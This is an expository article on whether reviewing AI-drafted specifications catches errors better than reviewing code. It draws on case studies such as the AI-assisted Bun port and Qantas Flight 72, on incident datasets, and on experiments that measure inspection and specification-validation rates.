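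In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all, the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that prose has a similar problem. OpenAI published a specification for a program called Symphony and invited people to have agents build it in any programming language. The specification is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code, but much of it consists of database fields, formulas and pseudocode. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs and, even after fixes, made no progress on a simple test task. More detail might have helped, but it would have made the specification even more like code.

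Tornhill recalls an earlier case of this in *A Blast from the Past*. Tornhill once worked with design diagrams that helped colleagues understand a system. Software vendors then extended the diagrams so that a machine could generate all the code from them, and the diagrams became too bloated for people to read.

Specifications are short because they leave out details. This is harmless when the details don't matter, such as the name of a variable, but dangerous when the agent has to guess one that does. A team can still benefit from reviewing an incomplete specification. Livshits recommends reserving formal proof for critical parts and using simpler checks elsewhere, such as automatically testing a general rule on thousands of random inputs. A sentence limiting the total air a pump may deliver in 15 minutes is easy to read and leaves the programmer free to decide how to enforce it, although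 it is difficult to know which sentences to write.

### Learning from running software

Other developers think the contrast between reviewing specifications and reviewing code is exaggerated, because people find out what they want by using software. *Fragments* (2026) quotes Kent Beck, one of the founders of agile development, as finding it "bizarre" to assume that nothing learned during implementation would change the specification. Agile teams build a small working version, show it to users and revise it. The sicpers.info article *Is spec-driven development the end of Agile software development?* argues that the purpose of this process is to discover the specification, and that such a team may end up with a more detailed one than a team that wrote everything down first.

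Some advocates accept much of this. Brooker (2026), an Amazon engineer who promotes the approach, says in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* that a project's requirements are very rarely all known at the start. Brooker proposes revising the specification repeatedly and having AI update the code each time. The remaining disagreement is about how much effort to put into review before there is something to try.

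The interviews by Agarwal and colleagues support both sides. Some people discovered what they wanted by reading an agent's draft and asking whether it was right. Others had only a vague idea until they built a prototype, and people's intentions generally kept developing during implementation.

Fast AI coding strengthens the case for trying things out. When a prototype took a month to build, catching an error on paper saved a month's work, but it saves much less if an agent can build the prototype in an afternoon. For a medical pump, though, the main harm from a specification error is the injury it could cause, and faster coding doesn't reduce that. The team can experiment on a laboratory bench instead of on patients, but those experiments cover only the air bubbles someone thinks to try.

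### Rewriting a program that already works

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once and translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

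The new Bun was supposed to behave like the old one, so the old code served as the specification, and nobody had to work out from scratch what Bun should do. Bun also had a test suite that made more than a million individual checks and worked on both versions. Sumner did write and review some documents first, but they covered how to translate the program, such as a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He also tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

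Even with this much to compare against, some errors got through. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Several came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the released Rust version skipped an action that the Zig version had always performed.

The port also copied an old off-by-one error. A separate translation mistake lowered a limit on the number of filenames, so real projects could now reach the faulty line. Bun crashed there. Comparing the two versions could not have exposed the original error, because both contained it.

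Other showcase projects had similar help. Those discussed in Breunig's *the spec driven development triangle* (2026) all used large test suites from existing software, such as the tests for Python and for the C language. Their success is impressive evidence of what AI can build when someone has already decided what the program should do, but it is much weaker evidence about new products, where making that decision is most of the difficulty.

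A new version of an older pump falls between these two cases. Engineers can send the same stream of small bubbles through both pumps, and only the old one will stop if it has a cumulative limit. If the old pump also lacks the limit, both keep running and engineers won't discover the omission from the comparison.

### Questions on which the three views differ

Some of the disagreement is about taste and working habits. The rest depends on facts that researchers could measure:

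- **How quickly do reviewers find errors in specifications and in code?** With the invented values above, specification review comes first as long as it finds errors at least a fifth as fast as code review. People who stress how hard omissions are to see expect a low rate for the errors that matter most.
- **How carefully do people read AI-drafted specifications?** The advocates' case assumes readers who think about each requirement. It is much weaker if most of them skim.
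- **How much of a program's behaviour does the specification settle?** If agents follow it closely and the details it omits are unimportant, reviewing it covers most of what users will experience. Otherwise someone still has to check the code.
- **Which specification errors come to light when people use the software, and how soon?** Developers who prefer to learn from running software expect most of them to appear early and do little damage. In a safety-critical system, the exceptions matter more than the average.
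- **How often does a team have an independent reference?** An older program, a safety standard or a reviewer from another team could serve as one.
- **What share of serious failures begins with the specification?** If the share is small, even a high escape rate would not justify moving many reviewers away from code.

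## What incident records say about specification errors

Estimates of the share of failures that begin with the specification range from about 5% to 44%. Much of the spread arises because some researchers studied accidents while others studied errors that engineers found in testing, and because they used different rules for deciding whether a missing check was a mistake in the specification or in the code.

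### Accidents in industrial control systems

The 44% comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) covers 34 incidents in which control systems failed, including gas releases, amputations and a drilling rig that began to list. HSE described 12 in detail and summarized the causes of the other 22. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a news item for facilities managers, gives the percentages for the primary causes. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

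| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

HSE attributed 15 incidents to the specification and five to design or implementation, a ratio of 3 to 1. With so few cases, assigning three of the specification incidents to design instead would have cut the ratio to 1.5 to 1. The cases also may not be typical, because HSE published them to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. They concern whole control systems, not just software, and the analysis dates from 1995, although HSE still considers the findings valid.

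Even a reliable ratio of incidents depends on escape rates, but also on how many errors of each kind engineers make and how much harm those errors do. Suppose escaped errors of both kinds are equally harmful. If specification errors escape five times as often as code errors, as in the earlier invented example, HSE's ratio would mean that engineers make three specification errors for every five code errors. If both kinds escape equally often, it would mean that they make three specification errors for every code error. HSE had no count of the errors that reviewers caught or that never did any harm, so its figures cannot show which is closer to the truth.

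### Requirements errors that testing caught

Engineers testing two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, found many specification errors, although the escape-rate model assumed that testing against the specification finds none. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) traced 387 errors found during integration and system testing. Of these, 209 were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, Lutz asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what weakness in the process had made that mistake likely.

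About half of the safety-related errors were functions that existed but did the wrong thing. The others were missing operations, wrong conditions or limits, and faulty interfaces. Interface errors came mostly from poor communication between teams. The main human mistake behind the non-interface errors was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases the requirement was missing from the documents. Errors without safety consequences came more often from the design stage.

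This is some evidence that specification errors do more damage on average than other errors. Wrong conditions and limits were safety-related in 73% of cases, compared with 54% for all the errors. The pump's wrong bubble threshold would be an error of this kind.

But engineers caught all of these errors before launch. This suggests that testing can reveal mistakes in the requirements, although Lutz could not say how many the tests missed.

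Later work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) helps explain how testers can find a requirement that nobody wrote. Engineers there file an anomaly report whenever a spacecraft does something unexpected, whether or not it violates a requirement. They therefore judge test results partly by their own knowledge of the spacecraft. In one test, for example, engineers discovered that a component had to wait for a motor to finish its first move. A tester who compared results only with the written requirements would have had no reason to report the problem.

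Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, classified 326 anomaly reports from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers and 189 critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. Each researcher classified every report separately, and they then settled their disagreements. These are the reports that taught engineers something about the requirements:

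| What engineers discovered | In testing | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| A missing requirement, which they added to the software | 35 | 11 |
| A new requirement, which they met by changing a procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Their own misunderstanding, which led them to improve the documents | 5 | 3 |
| Their own misunderstanding, which led to no change | 22 | 4 |

The last two rows cover reports in which people were mistaken about software that worked correctly. Lutz and Mikulski still consider these reports useful, because behaviour that surprises a tester may also surprise an operator during the mission.

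A lower figure comes from AT&T. Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, surveyed engineers about the problems they had handled while testing one release of a system with more than a million lines of code. Requirements accounted for 4.9% of the reports, design for 10.6% and coding for 18.2%. Most of the others were duplicates, problems with the tests, or false alarms. Requirements made up about 15% of the reports in the three development categories.

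Engineers found most of the requirements faults late in testing, which Perry and Stieg blame on imprecise and incomplete documents. The low number of these faults may partly reflect the age of the system. Only 15–20% of the code was new in each release, so years of use had already tested many of the older requirements. The survey data are also less reliable because about a third of the questionnaires never came back, some engineers answered up to nine months after fixing the fault, and management did not allow the researchers to check the answers.

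### Errors that survived into use

Missing or incomplete requirements accounted for similar shares of the problem reports before and after launch in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004). The rover reports from before launch, extended to a set of 463, included 218 about flight software, and 46 of those (21%) involved such a requirement. Among critical reports from spacecraft in flight, 11 of 44 (25%) did. If testing detected almost no missing requirements, their share should be much larger after launch than before it.

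These shares allow a rough check on the escape-rate model. If testing caught 80% of the other flight-software problems, it must have caught about 76% of the missing requirements for their share to rise only from 21% to 25%. Using 76% in the earlier example lowers the specification escape rate from 28% to about 7%, close to the 5.6% for code errors.

The estimate is crude because the two sets of reports came from different spacecraft, the flight set contained only critical problems, and neither set includes errors that never caused trouble in flight. Spacecraft teams also test the software together with the hardware and have people who know how both should behave, so a team whose tests all come from an AI-drafted specification is unlikely to do as well.

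*Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, by Lutz and Mikulski, examines 11 requirements that engineers added after launch. Seven dealt with rare events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft. Four made up for hardware that had failed or had unexpected limits, such as a solar panel that did not fully deploy. Hardly any of the 11 corrected an earlier mistaken requirement, and Lutz and Mikulski conclude that testing removes faulty requirements well.

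That conclusion is reasonable for requirements that contain a mistake. But a missing rule for a rare event is also a specification error, and the errors that got through were of this kind. Lutz and Mikulski call the missing requirements "hard" and doubt that changes to the requirements process could readily have prevented them. The cumulative air limit in the pump example would have been easier to foresee because the hospital already knew about it.

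An older study appears to show that few specification errors survive review and testing. In *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) examined the 100 most recent error reports from each of two military aircraft projects. Both systems were already in use, so Glass assumed that these errors had survived the earlier reviews and tests. Glass read the handwritten reports and developed categories from the errors they described. The largest category was omitted logic, with 60 of the 200 errors. These programs lacked code they should have had, often because a condition left out some piece of data. Only 11 errors were classified as inadequate requirements, and ten of those came from one project.

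The categories overlap, so an error could count as both omitted logic and an inadequate requirement. The requirements count may be too low. Glass left out changes users wanted that were not errors, and a request for a cumulative air limit could easily have been counted as one of those. The form had boxes for coding and design errors but none for requirements errors, so an analyst would have had to describe those under "Others".

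At least 49 of the 60 cases of omitted logic were not classified as requirements errors, because only 11 errors in total were. In those 49 or more cases, programmers, reviewers and testers had apparently overlooked something that the specification stated or implied. One analyst's explanation was "insufficient brain power applied during design". Glass's results suggest that omissions are hard to find in code too, even when engineers have a specification to compare it with.

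### Aerospace incidents and the problem of hindsight

The broadest recent dataset covers 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023, 90% of them in aerospace. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* describes the dataset. Two NASA teams collected every case they could document reliably and answered the same questions about each. They judged that 22 incidents (40%) involved an "absence of code" and 10 (18%) were ordinary programming mistakes, such as typing errors and badly timed operations.

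Prokop doubts that the 40% is the share of accidents that specification errors cause. The teams asked whether someone could have averted the problem by adding code, and after an accident the answer is often yes. One of the 22 is a SpaceX cargo capsule lost in a launch failure in 2015. Different software might have opened its parachutes and saved it, but the missing code did not cause the launch failure.

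In another case, in 2007, the computers on a group of F-22 fighters crashed when the planes crossed the International Date Line. A requirement to handle the date line would have prevented this, but Prokop thinks that real requirements are rarely so detailed and that realistic testing might have been a better way to find the problem. If so, a reviewer could have approved an F-22 specification without this requirement and not overlooked anything that specifications usually include.

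The line between specification errors and programming errors is just as uncertain. Prokop's dataset lists the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 as a programming error, because a number was too large for the format into which the software converted it. Easterbrook (2005) explains in university lecture slides that the software came from Ariane 4, where analysis had shown that such a large number was physically impossible. To save processing time, engineers had left out a safeguard, and nobody thought it wise to change software that had worked well. On this account, the code suited Ariane 4, and the mistake was to assume that Ariane 4's requirements also suited Ariane 5.

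Prokop links the only real infusion pump in the dataset, the BD Alaris, to 55 injuries and one death. The teams classified its error as a programming mistake rather than missing code, so it does not fit the pattern of the invented pump.

Prokop leaves the root causes for further study, so the dataset cannot show how many of the 22 omissions were already in the requirements, how many arose when programmers overlooked a requirement, and how many nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The teams put nine of the 55 incidents in a category for unforeseeable problems. One of these was an accident on a Qantas airliner, which had an official investigation detailed enough to let us look at the individual checks.

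### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the cause in *In-flight upset* (2011).

The flight computers were reacting to false data about the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing can lose lift, so the computers push the nose down. The aircraft had three units supplying the measurement. From the explanations by ATSB and by FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, the computers handled disagreement between the units roughly as follows:

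1. They compared the values from the three units.
2. If one value differed too much from the others, they kept using the last valid value for 1.2 seconds.
3. They then had to take a new value before they could begin another such pause.

One unit began to send occasional false values, or spikes. The first spike in a pair started the pause, as intended. The second arrived 1.2 seconds later, just after the pause ended, and the computers accepted it as genuine. It indicated a dangerously large angle, so the computers pushed the nose down.

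Each rule had a sensible purpose. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre, so the computers needed a new one when that time was up. The software carried out the rules as the designers intended, so a reviewer who compared the code with the algorithm would have found that they matched.

The algorithm served as a specification for the programmers, but unlike in the pump example, engineers could check it against higher-level requirements. One of these was that the aircraft should behave acceptably if one of the three angle-of-attack values ran away. A few short spikes are arguably not a runaway value, so the algorithm could meet the wording of that requirement and still cause the accident. But the requirement's purpose was clear enough, and Airbus told the ATSB that its engineers had considered both runaway values and spikes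 from a single unit. They concluded that the algorithm could handle both, and missed the problem that led to the accident.

Several checks came close to finding it:

| Check | What happened | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Failure analysis by the supplier of the unit | The analysis did not include repeated spikes that the unit failed to detect | Listing that type of failure |
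| System safety assessment | Engineers identified the dangerous nose-down command, but only one cause: two units giving false data at once | Considering two spikes from one unit, 1.2 seconds apart |
| Simulations and tests of the algorithm | They revealed no problem | Sending a second spike just as the pause ended |
| Review by the aviation authority | The authority probably did not discuss this design change with Airbus | A closer look at the change |

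The timing test was probably the most practical opportunity, because the algorithm included the interval to test. A reviewer could have asked what would happen if the new value at the end of the pause was also false. A tester could then have sent pairs of spikes at intervals just below, at and above 1.2 seconds. The tester would have needed to judge the result by whether the aircraft behaved safely, because a nose-down command would have been correct according to the algorithm.

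This makes the "unforeseeable" label debatable, but hindsight makes the test look more obvious than it was. Airbus engineers knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but they had seen very few on any one flight. Airbus also told investigators that it could not test every combination of inputs. This was the only known case in which the flaw caused a nose-down command in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

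The 1.2-second pause was part of a correction to an earlier specification error. The first version of the algorithm came from the smaller A320 and had passed its reviews and safety assessment. During a test flight in December 1991, engineers discovered that it could reject a correct value when two units on the other side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong. They redesigned the algorithm and added the pause, but the redesign introduced another specification error, which went undetected for almost 17 years.

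According to ATSB investigators, experts widely agree that when software contributes to accidents, the fault usually lies in the requirements rather than the code. The investigators cite two works for this, one of which is Lutz's 1993 study of errors that engineers caught in testing. They also note that nobody had systematically measured how much software design problems contribute to flight control incidents. This agreement deserves some weight, but it is not a separate measurement to add to the datasets.

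### Whether late corrections cost more

Advocates of early specification review often add that a requirements error costs many times more to correct once the system is built than while it is still on paper. The usual source is Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). One widely copied chart based on the book shows a 40-fold increase in effort between the requirements stage and acceptance testing.

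Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, looked for evidence that issues become harder to resolve the longer they are left, and found only nine sources that used data from real projects. Four of those were the 1970s studies that Boehm had relied on. They could no longer obtain the underlying data for most of the claims. In one often-cited comparison of nine supposed studies, only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

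Researchers tested the belief that defects take more effort to resolve the longer they stay in a project. They used data from 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time and every defect they removed. To estimate the effort per defect, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed. In the great majority of comparisons, defects that had stayed in the project for longer took no more effort to resolve.

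This is better evidence than repeated citations of a 1981 chart, but it covers only part of the question. All the projects followed the Team Software Process, and two of the researchers worked for the organization that developed and promotes it. Its users check their work after every stage, which could stop errors from spreading far enough to become expensive. Most projects were small, with a median length of 61 days and 4,200 lines of code. The researchers list 67 that began with requirements and 81 that began with design. The data stop before delivery, and even a spelling mistake found in review counted as a defect. The results therefore provide little evidence of what it costs to correct a missing safety rule in a large system after its release.

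Other evidence is mixed. In a survey that Menzies and colleagues cite, engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much after delivery as early in development. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, the average time to correct certain non-critical defects rose only from 1.2 to 1.5 hours. Perry and Stieg mention internal AT&T figures that agreed with Boehm's. System size and the stage at which engineers find the error probably matter a great deal, and no single multiplier suits every project.

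In safety-critical systems such as the pump, injuries matter more than the cost of repairs. Glass considered an unsafe or unusable product by far the worst consequence of a late error. Airbus corrected the A330 by redesigning one algorithm, but at least 119 people had already been hurt.

### Incidents involving AI-drafted specifications

These datasets cannot show whether AI-drafted specifications lead to more or fewer accidents, because most of the cases are decades old and none of the datasets classifies errors by who or what wrote the requirement. Prokop's list runs to 2023, but its categories cover only how the software failed and where the error was. If an accident in 2025 or 2026 began with an AI-written requirement, or with an AI-drafted test plan that left out the decisive test, it would look the same on such a list as one that began with a human mistake.

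The records are still useful for choosing what to check. People writing requirements have missed rare events, set wrong limits and overlooked the behaviour of neighbouring hardware, and an AI system can make the same mistakes. It could also be better than a person at thinking of unusual conditions. The old records can't be used to estimate how likely either is.

Investigators can sometimes trace a requirement to its origin if the developers kept enough records. The ATSB traced the A330's flaw to a redesign in 1991–92 and learned which failures the engineers had considered. For a product developed with Kiro, investigators would need the user's original prompt, the agent's first draft and the history of later edits. From the final requirements file alone, they could see that a rule was missing or wrong, but not whether the agent or the user was responsible, or whether anyone had read the draft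 before approving it.

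## How many errors reviewers find in specifications and in code

Incident records omit the errors that reviewers caught, so they cannot be used to estimate the escape-rate model's two review rates, s for specifications and c for code. Experiments can provide rough estimates. Researchers give reviewers a document with known errors and count how many the reviewers find. In the experiments below, people wrote the specifications and the code, so the results also give a baseline for judging how well people review AI drafts.

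### Requirements inspections by students and professionals

In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili asked 48 graduate students to inspect two requirements documents in teams of three. The documents described a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator (24 pages) and a car's cruise control (31 pages). Each began with an overview in English, but most of the rest was in a formal notation based on tables.

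The researchers searched the documents for existing errors instead of planting any, and found 42 in the water-level specification and 26 in the cruise-control specification. The original authors had made some of these errors, and the researchers had accidentally introduced others when adapting the documents to a standard format. A team's score was the share of these errors that it reported. Each reviewer read alone for up to two hours, and the team then met for up to two hours to pool its findings.

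The teams used three reading methods:

- Ad hoc: reviewers had a list of error types and looked for all of them in whatever way they liked.
- Checklist: every reviewer had the same detailed questions, such as what happens if input arrives faster than the system can process it.
- Scenario: each reviewer followed a different step-by-step procedure aimed at one class of error. One looked for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions.

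In a second paper, *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies. The table shows the average share of known errors a team found.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
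| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenario | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Across both documents, student teams found 51% of the errors with scenarios and 35% with the other two methods. Professional teams found 38% with scenarios and 21% with the other two. The advantage of scenarios was statistically significant in both groups, but each figure for professionals in the table is the average of just two teams, so the differences between single cells mean little.

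The professionals who used a checklist found 16% of the errors, while those who read ad hoc found 26%. This suggests that the checklists that tools such as Spec Kit give reviewers may not help, although a team could write a better one for its own product.

Surprisingly, the professionals did worse than the students. The students were taking a course in formal methods, which may have made the tabular notation easier for them, and the professionals fitted the work into their own schedules. Porter and Votta point out that reviewers in practice may know more about the product than the students did. A cruise-control engineer might have found errors that neither group noticed.

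The scenarios addressed only about half of the errors that the checklist covered, so even reviewers who followed them perfectly could find the rest only through luck or extra effort. Later evidence for scenarios is also mixed. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) mentions two student experiments that did not confirm the advantage. The researchers who ran them thought their students lacked experience of the domain and had too much to learn at once. A combined analysis of five experiments still favoured scenarios, but its estimate of how much they help was very uncertain.

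Teams helped because reviewers noticed different errors when reading alone. In one student team that read the cruise-control specification ad hoc, the three members found four, six and seven of the 26 errors, and the team reported ten. The meetings themselves added almost nothing. Professional teams first found 5.0% of the known errors in a meeting, but left out 6.7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that reviewers forgot some errors and that colleagues talked them out of others. In a review of the pump, colleagues could likewise talk a nurse out of reporting the danger of small bubbles.

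### Code inspections

Giving each reviewer a distinct job also works for code. In three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, Laitenberger and colleagues had pairs of inspectors look for defects in code. Some pairs used a checklist. Others used perspective-based reading, in which each inspector takes the standpoint of someone who will depend on the code and produces something from it, such as a set of test cases. The pairs using perspective-based reading found more defects and spent less effort per defect.

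The Bosch researchers also mention that requirements inspections often involve more people than other kinds, because reviewers have no earlier specification to check the requirements against. Companies were evidently adding reviewers for this reason long before AI systems began drafting requirements.

In an experiment with two AI-generated banking services, individual developers found about 52% of the errors in the code, whether or not they had the specification. A smaller experiment with human-written code gave a similar figure and has the advantage that the same people also reviewed a design.

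### The same reviewers on a design and on code

*Software inspection benchmarking* (Wohlin, Aurum and colleagues, 2002) still listed as an open question whether requirements and code inspections differ in effectiveness. The clearest test would have the same people review both. *Are Good Code Reviewers Also Good at Design Review?* (Uwano, Monden and Matsumoto, 2008) came close, but its reviewers read a design document instead of requirements.

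Nine graduate students and one faculty member reviewed a design document and C code for a program that searches for rental houses by rent, floor space and distance from a station. They first read the 30-line design document, in which the researchers had planted nine defects: three contradictions of the requirements, three omissions, and three additions that nobody had asked for. They then reviewed 120 lines of code with 12 defects. They had a checklist for each task and no time limit.

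| | Design document | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defects found | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Average time | 24.9 minutes | 34.0 minutes |
| Defects found per hour (calculated from the averages) | 13 | 12 |

So the ten reviewers checked the design about as well and as quickly as the code. But they had a correct requirements specification throughout, and for the code review they also had a corrected design. They could find a missing function in the design by going through the requirements one by one. This suggests that a prose document is no harder to review than code as long as the reviewer has something reliable to compare it with. The experiment doesn't show how well they would have reviewed the requirements, which reviewers usually can't compare with anything reliable.

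In Uwano and colleagues' study, people who found more of the errors in code did not tend to find more of the errors in specifications. The correlation between the two detection rates was 0.05. With ten people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.66, so the study does not rule out a fairly strong link. Still, a team's best code reviewers may not be its best specification reviewers.

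### Why the rates do not compare directly

The gap between the professionals' 21% for requirements and the 58% for code is not reliable evidence that specification errors are far harder to find, because of the details of the experiments.

| Experiment | What people reviewed | Who reviewed it | Errors that counted | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues | Requirements, 24 and 31 pages | Teams of three students | 42 and 26 known errors | 35–51% |
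| Porter and Votta | The same requirements | Teams of three professionals | The same errors | 21–38% |
| Uwano and colleagues | Design, 30 lines | Individuals | 9 planted defects | 62% |
| Uwano and colleagues | Code, 120 lines | Individuals | 12 defects, mostly planted | 58% |
| Banking services | AI-generated code | Individual developers | Deviations from the rules | 52% |

A person can read 30 lines several times in 25 minutes, but can barely get through 31 pages of tables in two hours. Planted defects may also be easier to spot than natural ones, because a researcher has to think of them and wants them to be clearly wrong. Both differences make the requirements task harder. The requirements reviewers worked in groups of three, which made their task easier, so the gap would be wider if individuals were compared.

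*An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, by McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, describes two sets of inspections at AT&T. In 20 design inspections, reviewers found about 5% of the errors for the first time in the team meeting, compared with 33% in more than 100 code inspections. This difference may come from developers' habits and have little to do with whether they were reading designs or code. When the researchers asked developers how they worked, they learned that some searched for errors before the meeting, while others only familiarized themselves with the code beforehand and searched for errors during the meeting. High percentages also tended to be associated with particular developers.

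The detection rates for requirements are probably too high for omissions like the one in the pump example, because the list of known errors can leave such omissions out. Researchers can plant a missing function in a design by deleting something the requirements demand, but for natural errors in requirements, they can count only the ones they noticed themselves. If a cruise-control specification lacked a rule that neither its writers nor the researchers had thought of, missing it did not lower any team's score.

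### Capers Jones's estimates

Capers Jones, a consultant who worked on software quality at IBM in the 1970s, gives averages for American software projects in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2011). These averages seem to show directly how many errors reviewers find in specifications and in code. Jones counts defects per function point, a unit that measures a program's size by what it does for its users.

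| Where the defect began | Requirements | Design | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per function point | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Removed before delivery | 77% | 85% | 95% |
| Defects delivered per function point | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

By these figures, 23% of requirements defects reach customers, compared with 5% of coding defects. Delivered software therefore contains more than twice as many requirements defects as coding defects, even though projects begin with nearly twice as many coding defects.

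The percentages cover every check before delivery, including reviews, automatic analysis of the code and all rounds of testing. They therefore estimate one minus the escape rate and cannot be used as values for s and c. For formal inspections alone, Jones gives averages of 78% for requirements, 87% for designs and 85% for code. The gap between requirements and code is only seven points for inspections, compared with 18 points for all checks together. If the numbers are right, most of the difference arises after review, in testing that catches code errors but misses specification errors. The escape-rate model produces its gap in the same way.

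The numbers are "approximate" averages from more than 13,000 projects, and the article takes them from a book Jones co-wrote. Jones does not explain how the projects entered the sample, how many of them recorded requirements defects separately, or who decided whether a defect began in the requirements or the design. Some of his evidence comes from companies that hired him to assess their quality, which may not be typical. Nobody else can check any of this without the underlying data, which are also missing for most of the old claims about the cost of late corrections.

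Jones's measure probably overstates the share of requirements errors removed before delivery. It counts the defects that developers find before delivery and those that customers report in the next 90 days. If developers find 90 and customers report 10, the removal rate is 90%. Errors found later don't count, and the flaw in the Airbus A330's angle-of-attack algorithm went undetected for almost 17 years. Customers may also report a missing rule as a feature request, so it isn't counted as a defect. If developers blame the requirements whenever a customer changes their mind, that biases the rate downward.

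One of the article's worked examples also has an arithmetic mistake. It follows 5,000 defects through four rounds of testing and assumes that 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, but it subtracts these new defects from the total instead of adding them. The correct calculation leaves about 835 defects, not 613. The mistake does not affect the 77%, 85% and 95% figures, but those are best treated as an experienced consultant's estimates. They are weak evidence that specification errors escape more often, and even weaker evidence for the size of the difference.

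### Validating specifications written in logic

Each formula in a formal specification has exactly one meaning, which removes one source of difficulty. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for describing how a system's measurements may change over time. Its operator G means that a condition must hold throughout a period, and F means that it must hold at some moment in the period. If "air" stands for the total air the pump has delivered in the last 15 minutes, G[0,60](air < 1000) means this total stays below 1,000 microlitres throughout the next hour.

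Robotics researchers often describe such specifications as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone but its own authors. They then tested 62 people at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups.

Each participant worked through 30 problems about a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each problem gave a starting position and a specification of how the blue team would move. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. The possible answers were that the specification is valid, that it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or that it is invalid because it allows blue to lose. This is validation in the strict sense, because it checks whether the specification guarantees the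 intended result, a win. For example, a specification that made blue fetch the flag but allowed it to run into an opponent on the way would be invalid.

Participants scored 45% on average. Someone who picked among the three answers at random would score about 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would score about 50%.

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they usually approved those that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and approved the specification once they found it. The same habit would mislead a reviewer of the requirement that the pump "shall sound an alarm when it detects a large bubble". The reviewer could easily picture a pump that sounds the alarm and also stops, and miss that the requirement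 allows the pump to keep running.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (correlation 0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Participants preferred an English version of the formulas to the symbols but did not score significantly better with it, so the notation was probably only a small part of the difficulty.

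In a follow-up paper also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a teaching method in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. Participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, in which a player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. One group only gave answers. The other two groups had to draw three winning routes on the map before they could call a specification valid, or one losing route before they could call it invalid. For one of these groups, a program checked whether each route obeyed the specification.

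| Group | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time, but the differences in score were small enough to be due to chance. Each group had at most 18 people, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

The overall average was 65%, up from 45% in the 2023 experiment, but the 2024 experiment had only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. We can roughly correct for guessing by assuming that participants either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options. They would then have known the answer to about 18% of the problems in 2023 and 30% in 2024, a gain of about 12 percentage points rather than 20. The two experiments also differed in their tutorials and in the length of the formulas.

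When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. They understood the rules well enough to construct three good examples, and they took reassurance from them. A reviewer who confirms a few sensible scenarios generated by an AI tool could make the same mistake. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught.

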